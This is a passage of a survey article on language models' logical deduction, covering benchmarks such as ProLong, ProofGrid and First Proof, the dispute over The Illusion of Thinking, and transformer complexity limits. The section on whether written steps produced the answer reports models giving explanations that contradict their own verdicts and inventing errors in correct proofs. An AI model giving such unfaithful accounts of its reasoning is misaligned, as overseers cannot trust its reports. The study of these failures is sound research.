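| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84.7% | 28.9% | 4.0% | 1.0% |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 81.3% | 22.5% | 1.5% | 0.0% |

DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o1, which write long reasoning traces, did much better, but their accuracy also fell as the puzzles got harder. Lin and colleagues measured difficulty by counting how often a standard solver ran into a contradiction. On puzzles with fewer than 20 contradictions, o1-preview wrote about 400 tokens of reasoning per contradiction, but its traces stopped growing beyond about 30 contradictions.

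These are old models, and newer ones have mostly closed the gap. *From Natural Language to Exact Cover* (Skaisgiris, Pammer and colleagues, 2026) reports a top score of 91.7% overall on the official leaderboard in June 2026. LLM Stats' *ZebraLogic* page lists 97.3% for a version of Qwen3. Only 200 of the 1,000 puzzles are in the hardest group, so that model would have solved more than 86% of that group even if all its errors were in it. Skaisgiris and colleagues also made 400 larger puzzles, with up to eight houses and ten attributes. A small model, gpt-oss-20b, reached its output limit of about 30,000 tokens on every one without giving an answer, but it solved 85% when it only had to translate the clues for a solver.

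### The dispute over *The Illusion of Thinking*

Researchers were already arguing about output limits in 2025. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested reasoning models on puzzles whose solution is a list of moves. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves. Models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 solved small stacks, but their accuracy began to collapse at seven or eight disks and soon fell to almost zero. Near that point they also wrote shorter reasoning traces, even though they were well below their output limit. Putting the algorithm in the prompt did not help. Shojaee and colleagues saw these results as evidence of a fundamental limit on how these models reason.

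Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, blamed the design of the tests. In River Crossing, pairs of people have to cross a river in a small boat under certain restrictions. The puzzle has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat for three, but the test still marked models wrong for not solving it. In the Tower of Hanoi, models sometimes cut a long list of moves short and wrote that they were doing so to save space. Several models did very well when Lawsen asked for a short program that prints the moves for 15 disks, but this was based on only a few trials.

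Shojaee and colleagues then dropped the River Crossing problems with six or more pairs and the Hanoi problems with more than 12 disks, but stood by the rest. With eight disks, the first wrong move came at around move 40 of 255, and a limit on total length can't explain an error that early. Most models also failed River Crossing with three pairs, which takes only 11 moves. Lawsen himself estimates that 64,000 tokens are enough for 12 or 13 disks, so the collapse came well before the limit.

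An independent test supports parts of both positions. Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, had Gemini 2.5 Pro solve the Tower of Hanoi a few moves at a time, so that no single answer was long. It still began to fail at around eight disks. On solvable River Crossing problems, it succeeded with 100 pairs and a boat for four, but struggled much more with four or five pairs and a boat for three. Lawsen was therefore right about the unsolvable puzzles, but output limits explain only part of the Hanoi failures.

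Language models can do the task despite those failures. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes a system that solved the puzzle with 20 disks, which takes over a million moves. The system prompts a model for each move separately and repeats the prompt until one answer leads by a set number of votes. If a model is right 99% of the time and its repeated answers err independently, a lead of four votes cuts the error rate to about one in 100 million. The chance of getting a million moves right is then about 99%.

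Sinha and colleagues argue that failures like these are failures of execution, not reasoning, because the models have the right plan but make mistakes carrying it out. This distinction matters less for deduction, because forward chaining is a simple plan and nearly all of the work is in executing it correctly.

### Whether the same objections apply to ProLong

A Prolog interpreter confirmed every answer in ProLong, so the benchmark contains no unsolvable problems. However, Al-Negheimish and colleagues limited output to 64,000 tokens for most models and 82,000 for the Qwen models. The Qwen3.5 models often reached the limit before answering, even at depth 10, so their scores partly reflect the limit.

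GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4-mini and DeepSeek-V4-Pro averaged fewer than 20,000 tokens at every depth. At depth 12, a proof has fewer than 500 steps, and the token cap allowed more than 130 tokens per step. The cap therefore can't explain why accuracy had already fallen so far by then for models such as DeepSeek.

The objection is stronger at depth 20. Fewer than 20,000 tokens for about 4,250 steps is less than five tokens per step, which is too few for these models to have written out the whole proof on a typical problem. At ten tokens per step, a full proof would take more than 42,000 tokens, which leaves limited room for planning and checking. Some of the models might do better with a larger budget and an instruction to write out every step, and Al-Negheimish and colleagues acknowledge that more output could help.

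The models also had no tools. A Prolog interpreter would have made ProLong trivial, because a model would only have needed to copy in the program and report the result. Asking for a program made the Tower of Hanoi easy in a similar way.

Finally, all eight models came out between February and April 2026, so the results do not cover GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2. Newer models will probably handle longer proofs. A ProLong proof of depth 18 has about 11 times as many steps as one of depth 10. If errors are independent, a model that makes a tenth as many errors per step would therefore get roughly eight levels deeper before its accuracy fell to the same point.

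## Grading the proof as well as the answer

Suppose someone asks a model whether F follows in the home-care example. It answers "no", saying that rule 3 needs D and that Ann does not get an alarm button. The answer is right, but both reasons are wrong, because rule 3 needs E, and D does follow. A test that records only the answer gives this reply full marks.

Models often reach the right answer through flawed reasoning when there are few possible answers. On a yes/no question, a derivation that goes wrong at random still reaches the right answer about half the time. Arkoudas and Batzoglou measured the effect by showing models 300 short proofs, half of them flawed. OpenAI's o3 was right 92% of the time about whether a proof was correct, but only 82% when it also had to locate and describe the first error in a flawed proof. GPT-4o fell from 51%, about what guessing would score, to 23%.

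A program, a human expert or another language model can grade a derivation. A proof checker is a program that accepts a formal proof only if every step follows the rules of its logic, but somebody has to write the proof in a formal language first. The checker also can't verify that the formal statement means what the mathematician intended. OpenAI released 372 mathematical results in October 2026, 42% of them with a complete proof in Lean, a widely used proof checker. A few days later, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) pointed out in *On mass-produced math* that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems.

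Expert referees can read ordinary mathematical prose and judge whether a gap is harmless, but the work is slow and models' mistakes are hard to spot. Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future* describes models that cite a published result as if it were stronger than it is, or make a crucial mistake deep in a tedious calculation.

A language model is a much cheaper grader than a referee, but it can make the same kinds of mistakes as the model it is grading. It may also check less than readers assume. In *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026), a second model graded solutions to research problems by comparing their results with the published answers, which the paper acknowledges is not a review of the proofs.

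### ProofGrid

Arkoudas and Batzoglou's benchmark, ProofGrid, relies on a proof checker. Its main language is NDL, a small language for natural deduction. Natural deduction is a style of formal proof in which one can make an assumption, work out what follows from it, and then drop the assumption. The description of NDL fits in a short prompt, so a model can use the language without having seen it in training.

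Here is an NDL proof that if Ann is frail (A), she gets an alarm button (D), given that she lives alone (B):

```
assert premise-1 := B
assert premise-2 := ((A & B) ==> C)
assert premise-3 := (C ==> D)
# Goal: (A ==> D)

assume A {
  (A & B) BY both on A, B;
  C BY mp on premise-2, (A & B);
  D BY mp on premise-3, C
}
```

Inside the braces, A counts as established. `both` joins two established statements with "and", and `mp`, short for modus ponens, draws the conclusion of a rule whose condition holds. After the braces close, A is no longer assumed, and the proof has established "if A then D".

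ProofGrid has 15 tasks of four types. In proof writing, the model gets only the premises and the goal. In proof checking, it gets a finished proof and must determine whether it is correct and, if not, where the first error is. Proof masking hides small pieces of a correct proof. For example, the last step above might become `MASK1 BY mp on MASK2, C`, and the model would have to supply D and premise-3. Gap-filling removes whole steps or blocks of steps. In masking and gap-filling, any completion that makes the proof correct gets full credit.

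An ordinary checker rejects a proof over one missing bracket, which is little evidence of how well the model reasons. Arkoudas and Batzoglou therefore built a lenient version that repairs small slips and continues until the first substantive error. NDL has one rule for extracting the left half of an "and" statement and another for the right half. If a model uses the wrong one, the lenient checker accepts the step because the conclusion does follow. The checker stops when a step relies on something that isn't a premise, a current assumption or an earlier conclusion, or when the conclusion doesn't follow.

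Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 60% on proof writing with the strict checker and 94% with the lenient one. Across 24 models, the lenient checker raised scores by an average of 19 points. In one of its failed proofs, Gemini had the whole argument right but misread how NDL groups three statements joined by "and". The lenient score seems fairer for judging whether a model's inferences are valid. The strict score matters when another program has to use the proof. It is also relevant to deduction, because a model that mixes up two clearly defined rules is not following the rules it was given.

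The table shows results for the newest models in the study. Where a model had to write part of a proof, the results are from the lenient checker. Lengths are medians, and for proof writing they are based on the shortest correct proof any model found.

| Task | Length in lines | Claude Opus 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing, easy | 19 | 99% | 99% | 98% | – |
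| Checking, easy | 29 | 92% | 94% | 92% | – |
| Masks, easy | 25 | 89% | 98% | 90% | – |
| Gaps, easy | 40 | 94% | 92% | 93% | – |
| Checking, hard | 823 | 65% | 48% | 64% | 44% |
| Masks, hard | 400 | 6% | 34% | 32% | 38% |
| Gaps, hard | 399 | 0% | 25% | 35% | 51% |

The hard masking task is the most informative because its proofs are longer but easier line by line. Fewer than 1% of its inference steps are completely hidden, compared with 16% in the easy set, so the model less often has to work out a whole step from the rest of the proof. Arkoudas and Batzoglou tried some of the long problems by hand and made steady progress. The models' low scores are about what one would expect from small errors adding up over hundreds of masks. However, each problem had a 30-minute time limit, and running out of time counted as a failure, so some failures may not be mistakes in logic.

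Models did even worse on hard proof checking than the table suggests. Of the 50 proofs, 41 were correct, so a program that approved everything would be right about whether a proof is correct 82% of the time. The best model, Claude Opus 4.5, was right 69% of the time. Rare errors are again enough to explain this, because a checker that wrongly flags one line in 1,000 will approve only about 44% of correct 823-line proofs.

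Checking and writing proofs also seem to be partly separate skills. Claude Opus 4.5 came last on the hard masks and gaps but first on the hard checking, while GPT-5.4 did the reverse. With 50 problems per task, each score has a margin of error of up to about 13 points, but some of these differences are much larger. So a model that writes good proofs may not be good at grading them.

These models date from late 2025 and early 2026, and newer ones are better at formal proof. At the end of October, four models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1, were tied at 100% on Vals AI's *ProofBench* (2026), which tests writing formally verified mathematical proofs. They would probably also do better than the older models on ProofGrid, although a perfect score for writing mathematical proofs doesn't show that a model can check an 800-line proof.

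### Steps that a model both writes and rejects

Unlike forward chaining, language models often treat the same step differently from one time to the next. Arkoudas and Batzoglou found that a model may write a proof with an invalid step and then correctly reject that step when given it on its own. They call this epistemic instability.

The Epistemic Stability Index measures how well a model's judgments in one task agree with its judgments in a related task. For example, one can compare the inferences in a model's own proofs with its answers when asked separately whether those conclusions follow. Even the strongest models were highly unstable, including on tasks where they scored well. This instability means that the models aren't applying one fixed set of rules. High stability wouldn't be enough to show that a model's reasoning is sound, though, since a model that made the same mistake everywhere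 would be perfectly stable.

GPT-5 was inconsistent when checking NDL proofs. One NDL rule turns "it is not the case that Ann both isn't frail and lives alone" into "either Ann is not not frail, or she doesn't live alone". Shortening "not not frail" to "frail" takes another rule. GPT-5 marked several proofs wrong for skipping that extra step, but accepted another proof with a structurally identical skip. Models also sometimes wrote a correct proof and later rejected it.

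GPT-5 may have accepted the proof because it missed the skipped step, but oversights of this kind can't explain every case. In NDL, two statements are complementary if either one is the negation of the other. GPT-5.2 wrote in one problem that "not B" and "not not B" are not complementary, and in another it correctly explained why B and "not B" are. It spelled out its reasoning both times, so it was applying two different definitions.

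If a model can detect its own bad steps when it sees them alone, having it review a proof one step at a time should catch some errors. But because its judgments are inconsistent, the model will also reject some good steps, which limits how far one can trust the review.

### Step-by-step scores and whole-proof scores

A grader who looks at a proof's steps has to decide how to turn them into a score. Yang, Chen and Sattler (2026) used two measures in *Large Language Model for OWL Proofs*. OWL is a formal language for ontologies, large collections of statements about how categories relate. One ontology in the study, the medical terminology Snomed CT, has more than 350,000 such statements.

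Most of these proofs are chains of the form "every A is a B, and every B is a C, so every A is a C." Others are less direct. For example, suppose that viral pneumonia is always located in a lung, every lung is a respiratory organ, and anything located in a respiratory organ is a respiratory disease. It follows that viral pneumonia is a respiratory disease, even though no chain of categories connects the two.

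Yang and colleagues chose 490 conclusions from three ontologies and mixed the statements needed for each proof with irrelevant ones on similar subjects. The model had to pick out the statements it needed, reduce each to its relevant part, and write a derivation. A step counts as correct if its conclusion follows from its premises and each premise is either a given statement or the result of an earlier correct step. A derivation counts as correct only if every step is correct.

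Because a step counts as correct only if the earlier steps it uses are also correct, an early mistake can lower the step-by-step score more than a late one. In a five-step chain where each step uses the one before, a mistake in the last step gives a score of 80%, while a mistake in the first gives 0%, even if the other four inferences are valid by themselves. The whole-proof score is 0 in both cases. One therefore can't predict whole-proof accuracy by raising step-by-step accuracy to the power of the number of steps.

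Yang and colleagues found that o4-mini and Qwen3-32B did well overall but struggled when the proof was more than a simple chain. The complexity of the logic mattered more than whether the statements were in formal notation or English. Large amounts of irrelevant information lowered performance by up to 47%, and missing premises by up to 38%. The models tested were older, mostly small, and limited to 5,000 tokens, so the size of these drops may not carry over to current models, though the harm from irrelevant statements fits what QMFOL found with newer ones.

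### First Proof

ProofGrid deliberately leaves out mathematical knowledge. First Proof (2026), a nonprofit project run by mathematicians, tests AI systems on problems from actual research that mathematicians have solved but whose solutions they have not yet published. Its third batch, in October 2026, had ten problems in fields including geometry, topology, statistics and dynamics. The human proofs were at most 12 pages long. Each system had 24 hours for all ten problems, with one attempt at each and no human help.

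First Proof's *Third Batch Benchmark* (2026) describes double-blind grading by about thirty experts, with separate scores for correctness, exposition and the attribution of earlier work. Two or three referees scored each submission from −1 to 1, and a submission counted as correct if its average correctness score was at least 0.5. Submitting nothing scored 0, so a system did better to skip a problem than to submit a proof that was probably wrong.

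| System | Underlying models | Correct out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | GPT-6 Astra, plus models from Anthropic and Google | 9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6 Astra | 7 |
| MerLean | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol | 4 |
| Siege | Claude Opus 5.5 | 3 |
| Humanize | Kimi K3 | 0 |

Each of the ten problems was solved by at least one system. Only Siege left a large share unanswered, declining five. Humanize runs on an open-weight model, which anyone can download. All of its submissions contained major errors, and referees judged it generally less capable than GPT-5.2 Pro, the leading model of December 2025.

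The costs bear little relation to the scores. The ten problems cost $36 with GPT-6 Astra, $1,888 with ProofCouncil and about $2,000 with Humanize. ProofCouncil cost about fifty times as much as GPT-6 Astra and solved two more problems.

Correct proofs were not always well cited or clearly written. Referees found the citations adequate in only four of GPT-6 Astra's ten solutions and seven of ProofCouncil's. A third of ProofCouncil's answers received a negative average score for exposition.

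First Proof reports that ProofCouncil and OpenAI's model each solved two more problems than in the second batch in June, which implies earlier scores of seven for ProofCouncil and five for OpenAI's model. The paper *ProofCouncil* (2026) counts six and four. In *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet*, Howlett (2026) explains that the counts differ because the second batch accepted proofs whose flaws were minor and easy to fix, and some answers were close to that limit. Between the batches, costs fell from $3,200 to $1,888 for ProofCouncil and from $117 to $36 for OpenAI's model.

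That comparison is only a rough measure of progress. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) warns against pooling the two batches, because both the problems and the grading rules changed. Each batch also had only ten problems, so a difference of two could easily come from the choice of problems.

### Why research problems can be easier than long rule sets

Strangely, a system can solve research problems and still lose track of simple rules. GPT-5.5 Pro solved four or five research problems in the second batch, while GPT-5.5, a closely related model, scored 67% on ProLong at depth 20. So the contrast is probably not just a result of testing different models, although GPT-6 Astra is newer than any model in ProLong. There are several possible explanations, some better tested than others.

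Length is the best-supported explanation. ProLong proofs at depth 20 take thousands of steps, and none of them can be skipped. In ProofGrid's masking results, accuracy also collapses on longer proofs with easier steps. Nobody has tested whether the same thing happens with research mathematics, because First Proof capped the human proofs at 12 pages. Pages are also a poor measure of length here. Arkoudas and Batzoglou note that an argument a mathematician thinks of as two steps can take hundreds or thousands of formal ones. A 12-page proof may therefore involve a great deal of deduction, most of which the model doesn't have to write out.

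This is partly because it can cite known theorems. A citation replaces a long derivation with a single step, a shortcut that ProLong doesn't offer. Howlett describes models as particularly good at finding obscure references and trying out familiar techniques. In the third batch, GPT-6 Astra, ProofCouncil and MerLean all had web search. The mathematician Lauren Williams of First Proof thinks the problems no system solved were not necessarily harder, but further from the published literature, according to *最严苛数学能力测试结果出炉* (王, 2026), a Chinese news report on the second batch. Johannes Schmitt, of the ProofCouncil team, said instead that the models never found a key idea on some problems, and on others had the right approach but failed to complete the details. These are informed opinions, and testing them properly would require running the same system on the same problems with and without access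 to the literature.

Repeated attempts and internal review have been tested somewhat more directly. ProofCouncil has an OpenAI model at its core and can consult other models when it gets stuck. *ProofCouncil* reports that the system solved six problems in the second batch at about $350 each, while a single query to GPT-5.5 Pro solved four at about $12 each. The gap was again two problems in the third batch. This suggests that the extra work helps, but it doesn't show which part, since ProofCouncil differs from a single query in its choice of models as well as in the reviewing. More machinery may not always be better, since MerLean also used GPT-6 Astra but solved three fewer problems than GPT-6 Astra did alone.

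Review by an outside system can't be the main explanation, because GPT-6 Astra solved seven problems without it. But some review may be hidden from users. Howlett describes GPT-5.5 Pro as several models combined in one product, and reports that companies use other models to check the base model's work and prompt it to keep trying.

The grading standards also differ. A referee can pass a proof with a small, easily repaired gap, but on ProLong, overlooking one fact out of thousands can make the answer wrong. On ProofGrid, ignoring minor slips raised scores by 19 points on average, which suggests how much lenient grading can matter. Measuring the same effect on First Proof would require referees to fail every proof with any error, and nobody has done this.

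### Whether the written steps produced the answer

These methods grade what a model writes, which may differ from how it reached the answer. Researchers call a reasoning trace faithful if it reflects the computation that produced the answer. A trace can be valid but unfaithful, for instance when a model gets an answer from a statistical shortcut and then writes a correct proof of it.

There is good evidence that written steps affect a model's answer. In 2025 experiments by Bertolazzi and colleagues, believable conclusions misled models much less when the models wrote out their steps. The same year, Sinha and colleagues planted wrong totals in an addition task, which led models without reasoning traces to make further mistakes. Both experiments changed the written text and observed a change in the output, which is much stronger evidence than finding a trace plausible.

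However, a trace can influence an answer without fully explaining it. When GPT-5.5 correctly judged a ProLong query unprovable but said this was because a certain fact was unprovable, when that fact could be proved, its argument could not have justified the verdict. The published summary of the trace isn't enough to determine whether something else produced the answer or the model made an error that happened to lead to the right verdict.

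ProofGrid has a more direct example of an explanation that contradicts the answer. GPT-4.1 declared a correct proof to be wrong and then had to describe the error. Partway through the description, it withdrew its objection, looked for another one, and concluded that the proof was correct after all. The explanation supported the opposite verdict, so it plainly did not lead to the one GPT-4.1 had given. Grok-4 did the same on another problem, over a full page. Several models also wrote noticeably longer descriptions of nonexistent errors than of real ones. DeepSeek-V3's averaged 424 characters for nonexistent errors and 281 for real ones. The models gave these explanations as part of their answers, though, and a trace written before the answer may be more closely connected to it.

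Arkoudas and Batzoglou warn against reading too much into traces. GPT-5.4's trace on one masking problem contains sensible remarks about which assumptions are in force at each point, but these remarks may only describe the problem and not record how the model solved it. Testing this would require altering individual steps and checking whether the answer changes accordingly.

Faithfulness may not matter much for a single proof. If a proof checker accepts the written steps, the conclusion follows from the premises no matter how the model found the steps. Faithfulness matters more for predicting what the model will do on the next problem, because a good proof written after the model has settled on an answer doesn't show that the process behind the answer will work again.

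## What a transformer can compute, and what it learns instead

A neural network can fail at deduction because no setting of its weights would carry out the procedure correctly, or because such a setting exists but training does not find it. Theorists have studied the first possibility and experimenters the second, and people sometimes use a result about one to explain a failure caused by the other.

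### The limit on a single pass

A transformer has a fixed number of layers, so a 12-layer model does 12 rounds of updates whether the input contains ten rules or ten thousand. Forward chaining can also work in rounds, if each round applies all the rules whose conditions are already on the list of known facts. It then needs as many rounds as the proof is deep. Proofs can be arbitrarily deep, so some need more rounds than the model has layers.

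*The Parallelism Tradeoff* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2022) made this precise by comparing transformers with circuits of threshold gates. A threshold gate counts how many of its inputs are 1 and compares the count with a fixed number, so a single gate can check whether all of its inputs are 1, whether any are, or whether more than half are. TC0 is the class of problems that these circuits can solve with a fixed number of layers and a number of gates that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input length n, such as n² or n³. It includes multiplying two long numbers.

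Merrill and Sabharwal proved that TC0 circuits can simulate any log-precision transformer, which stores each internal number in roughly log n bits for an input of length n. That is about 10 bits for a thousand words and 20 bits for a million, enough to record a position in the text but not the text itself. The proof replaces each component of the transformer with a small threshold circuit of fixed depth. Since the number of layers is also fixed, so is the depth of the whole circuit.

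The other half of the argument is that deciding whether a query follows from definite clauses is P-complete. The class P contains the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in a time bounded by a fixed power of n. This problem is in P because forward chaining is fast, and it is P-complete because a simple translation can also turn any problem in P into a question about definite clauses. Merrill and Sabharwal list it in a slightly different form called HORN-SAT, which allows prohibitions such as "A and B are not both true" and asks whether all the statements can be true together. The two forms are equivalent for this purpose. In the home-care example, D follows exactly when adding "D is false" makes the statements contradictory.

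If some log-precision transformer could answer every definite-clause query in one pass, however large the problem, TC0 circuits could too. Through the translation, those circuits could then solve every problem in P, so TC0 and P would be the same class. Most complexity theorists doubt this, because every polynomial-time computation could then be done in a fixed number of parallel rounds. So if TC0 differs from P, no log-precision transformer can answer every definite-clause query in one pass.

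The difficulty comes largely from rules with more than one condition. If every rule had a single condition, one could merge "A gives B" and "B gives C" into "A gives C". Each round of merging neighbouring rules would halve the length of a chain, so a chain of 1,000 rules would take about ten rounds. Nobody knows a comparable method that works for all rules of the form "A and B give C".

Nobody has proved that TC0 differs from P either, and a proof does not seem close. Hitzler, Rayan and colleagues note in *Deep Deductive Reasoning is a Hard Deep Learning Problem* that, as far as anyone has shown, three layers of threshold gates could solve every problem that takes exponential time, if one may design an unrelated circuit for each input length. The AI-generated proofs of 2026 have not settled the matter. In November, Anthropic proved VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP, but the complexity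 theorist Lance Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) that the proof offers no technique for separating the traditional classes.

An unconditional limit is known only for a much harder problem, computing the permanent of a matrix, which is a sum like the determinant without the minus signs. Allender proved in 1999 that a strict version of TC0 cannot compute the permanent, and *A Logic for Expressing Log-Precision Transformers* (2022) shows that log-precision transformers fall within that version.

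Merrill and Sabharwal limit their result to inputs that are "large enough", without fixing a size, so a transformer may still solve all the small cases. The result therefore cannot explain why a particular model fails on a benchmark with proofs of depth 5 or 20. It also does not apply to a model that reads its own earlier output, as a model with a reasoning trace does.

### How written steps lift the limit

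A model that writes a reasoning trace does one pass for each token, and each pass can read the tokens from earlier passes. With 12 layers and 1,000 tokens of reasoning, the model does 12,000 rounds of updates in sequence instead of 12, and the number of rounds can grow with the size of the problem.

To work out how much this adds, theorists have transformers imitate Turing machines. A Turing machine is a simple mathematical model of a computer that reads and writes one symbol at a time on a long tape. As *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) describes the usual argument, the transformer uses its written tokens to keep track of the machine's state and of what is on the tape, and carries out the machine's steps one after another. According to the survey *What Formal Languages Can Transformers Express?* (2023), a transformer can simulate T steps of the machine with a number of tokens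 proportional to T. The power of the model depends on how many tokens it may write:

| Written tokens, for an input of length n | What a transformer can decide |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC0 |
| About log n | Only problems in L, which need very little memory |
| About n | Every pattern that a machine with a fixed number of states can recognise, but nothing that needs much more memory than the input takes up |
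| Up to a fixed power of n | Exactly the problems in P |

The middle rows come from *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023), which points out that L is relatively close to TC0. A short chain of thought may therefore add little computational power on a long problem.

The last row includes deduction with definite clauses, and this requires no unproved assumption. One can also see this without Turing machines. In the home-care example, the model could write "C" and then "D", adding one conclusion per pass. In each pass it only has to find one rule that adds something new, and it can check all the rules in parallel. The trace may be shorter than the proof if the layers combine several steps in one pass, which may be how some models solved ProLong problems while writing only a few tokens per step.

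The word "exactly" also implies an upper limit. Reasoning that allows "or" and "not" anywhere is NP-complete, so unless P equals NP, a transformer cannot solve every such problem in a number of written steps bounded by a fixed power of n.

All of these theorems are about what a transformer can represent. They show that suitable weights exist, usually by describing them, and *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* acknowledges that it does not analyse whether a model can learn them. Training starts from other weights and adjusts them to fit examples, so it may produce different weights from those in the proofs.

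Hitzler and colleagues argue that if deciding what follows in a logic takes exponential time in the worst case, then either generating correct training data or using it to train a network that is always right must be slow. If both were fast, running one after the other would solve the original problem quickly, which is impossible. This argument gives no reason to expect trouble with definite clauses, because forward chaining labels the training problems quickly. If networks fail to learn this kind of deduction, there must be another explanation.

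### A problem that BERT has the capacity to solve

Zhang and colleagues designed their problem set, SimpleLogic, so that a lack of capacity could not explain a model's failures. Every statement in a problem is about the same person, as in "Alice is shiny", and the meanings of the adjectives are irrelevant. A problem has between 5 and 30 adjectives, at most four times as many rules as adjectives, and one to three conditions per rule. The depth is at most 6. For a query that does not follow, depth measures roughly how far a search for a proof goes before it fails. The wording comes from a fixed template, so the model does not have to handle paraphrases.

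In one of the published problems, Alice is shiny, tender and lonely, and the question is whether she is dull. Three rules are enough to prove that she is, since lonely implies tame, tame implies friendly, and friendly implies dull. The problem contains more than 60 other rules.

Zhang and colleagues then worked out by hand a set of weights with which BERT solves such problems perfectly. The first layer turns every rule into a list of numbers with places for three conditions and one conclusion. If a rule has fewer than three conditions, each empty place holds a dummy condition that is always true. Each statement has a truth value and a numerical signature that identifies it.

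Every later layer does one round of forward chaining. It uses attention, the mechanism through which a transformer passes information between words, to match each condition with a conclusion that has the same signature and to copy over the truth value. The copying is slightly imprecise. A true condition ends up with a value between 0.8 and 1, and a false one with a value between 0 and 0.2. The layer then adds up the three values to get a sum s, and calculates the new truth value of the rule's conclusion as

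10 × [max(0, s − 2.3) − max(0, s − 2.4)]

If all three conditions are true, s is at least 2.4 and the formula gives 1. If even one is false, s is at most 2.2 and the formula gives 0. The imprecision therefore does not build up from layer to layer.

With n layers, this construction solves any SimpleLogic problem of depth n − 2 or less. BERT has 12 layers, so it can solve problems up to depth 10, more than the 6 that SimpleLogic requires. Zhang and colleagues programmed the construction and confirmed that it got every problem right while using only a small part of BERT's weights.

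### Two ways of generating the same kind of problem

To train BERT in the ordinary way, Zhang and colleagues used two methods to sample a large number of problems. Sampling uniformly from all possible problems would not have worked, because more than 99.99% of them have the maximum of 30 adjectives and 120 rules.

Rule-priority sampling randomly picks how many adjectives, rules and facts to use. It then generates the rules and facts at random, picks a query, and runs forward chaining to find the answer.

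Label-priority sampling chooses the answers before the rules. It arranges the adjectives in layers and randomly marks each one true or false. The true adjectives in the bottom layer become the facts. Each true adjective higher up gets a rule whose conditions are true adjectives from the layer below, and each false one gets a rule whose conditions are false. Finally, the generator adds random rules but leaves out any that would derive a false adjective from true ones.

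Each method supplied 560,000 problems, divided equally among the seven depths. The table gives BERT's accuracy, in percent, on new problems at each depth.

| Trained on | Tested on | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-priority | Rule-priority | 99.9 | 99.8 | 99.7 | 99.3 | 98.3 | 97.5 | 95.5 |
| Rule-priority | Label-priority | 99.8 | 99.8 | 99.3 | 96.0 | 90.4 | 75.0 | 57.3 |
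| Label-priority | Label-priority | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.9 | 99.9 | 99.7 | 99.7 | 99.0 |
| Label-priority | Rule-priority | 97.3 | 66.9 | 53.0 | 54.2 | 59.5 | 65.6 | 69.2 |
| Both | Both | 99.9 | 99.9 | 99.8 | 99.4 | 98.8 | 98.1 | 95.6 |
| Both | Modified label-priority | 98.1 | 97.2 | 92.5 | 80.3 | 65.8 | 55.6 | 55.2 |

Forward chaining would score 100 in every cell. The model trained on label-priority problems did worst, already failing at depth 1, where the proof needs only one rule. The model trained on rule-priority problems did much better. It lost almost no accuracy up to depth 2, so it may have learned something close to forward chaining for the first few steps, but by depth 6 its accuracy was not far above chance.

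When BERT was trained on both kinds of problem, it did well on both. But Zhang and colleagues then changed the label-priority method slightly so that queries tended to have more alternative proofs, and accuracy at depth 6 fell to 55.2%. They found no sign that adding further kinds of problem would eventually teach BERT to reason.

They consider these failures especially surprising because either method can, in principle, generate every SimpleLogic problem, but that seems to me less striking than it sounds.

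*Symbolic Reasoning for Large Language Models* (Van den Broeck, 2024) counts roughly 10³⁶⁰ possible problems in SimpleLogic. A sample of 560,000 covers almost none of them, and a problem that is typical of one sampling method may be extremely unlikely under the other. This objection makes the failure less surprising, but a model that had learned forward chaining would not be affected by how likely a problem was.

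### Why counting the rules helps

BERT must have used something other than the rules of logic to score so well on familiar problems. Zhang and colleagues looked for "statistical features", measurable properties of a problem that correlate with its answer. A model that relies on them has learned a statistical shortcut.

Their main example is the number of rules. Adding a rule to a set of definite clauses can add conclusions but never remove them. In the home-care example, F does not follow, but it would if we added the rule "D gives E". No extra rule could stop D from following. So if the facts stay the same, a randomly chosen query is more likely to follow when there are more rules.

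A tiny case shows how strong the effect can be. Suppose there are three statements, P, Q and R, where P is the only fact and R is the query. There are six possible rules with one condition and a different conclusion. R follows if the problem includes "P gives R", or if it includes both "P gives Q" and "Q gives R". If a generator picks some of the six rules at random, the chance that R follows is:

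| Number of rules | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that R follows | 17% | 40% | 65% | 87% | 100% |

If each of the five rule counts is equally common, someone who answers "yes" whenever there are at least three rules, without reading them, will be right 79% of the time.

The same thing happens in SimpleLogic. The answer to rule-priority problems is "true" 49.9% of the time when there are 38 rules, but 92.7% of the time when there are 80. The problem about whether Alice is dull has 66 rules, so a model that only counted rules would probably have guessed correctly.

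The argument relies only on the fact that extra rules never remove conclusions, so the pattern should appear in problems from any generator unless somebody has deliberately cancelled it out. Zhang and colleagues found it in rule-priority, label-priority and uniform samples. Its exact shape differed among the three, which explains why a model that has learned the pattern in one sample makes mistakes in another.

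### Why removing one feature is not enough

Discarding problems until the answers are balanced can cancel out a feature. Balancing the 2,322 rule-priority problems with 80 rules would leave only 339. To keep as many problems of each size as before, Zhang and colleagues had to generate ten times as many, about 5.6 million. Even then, they balanced only the problems with up to 80 rules, about 90% of the total. Going up to 110 rules would have taken more than a hundred times as many problems as they wanted to keep.

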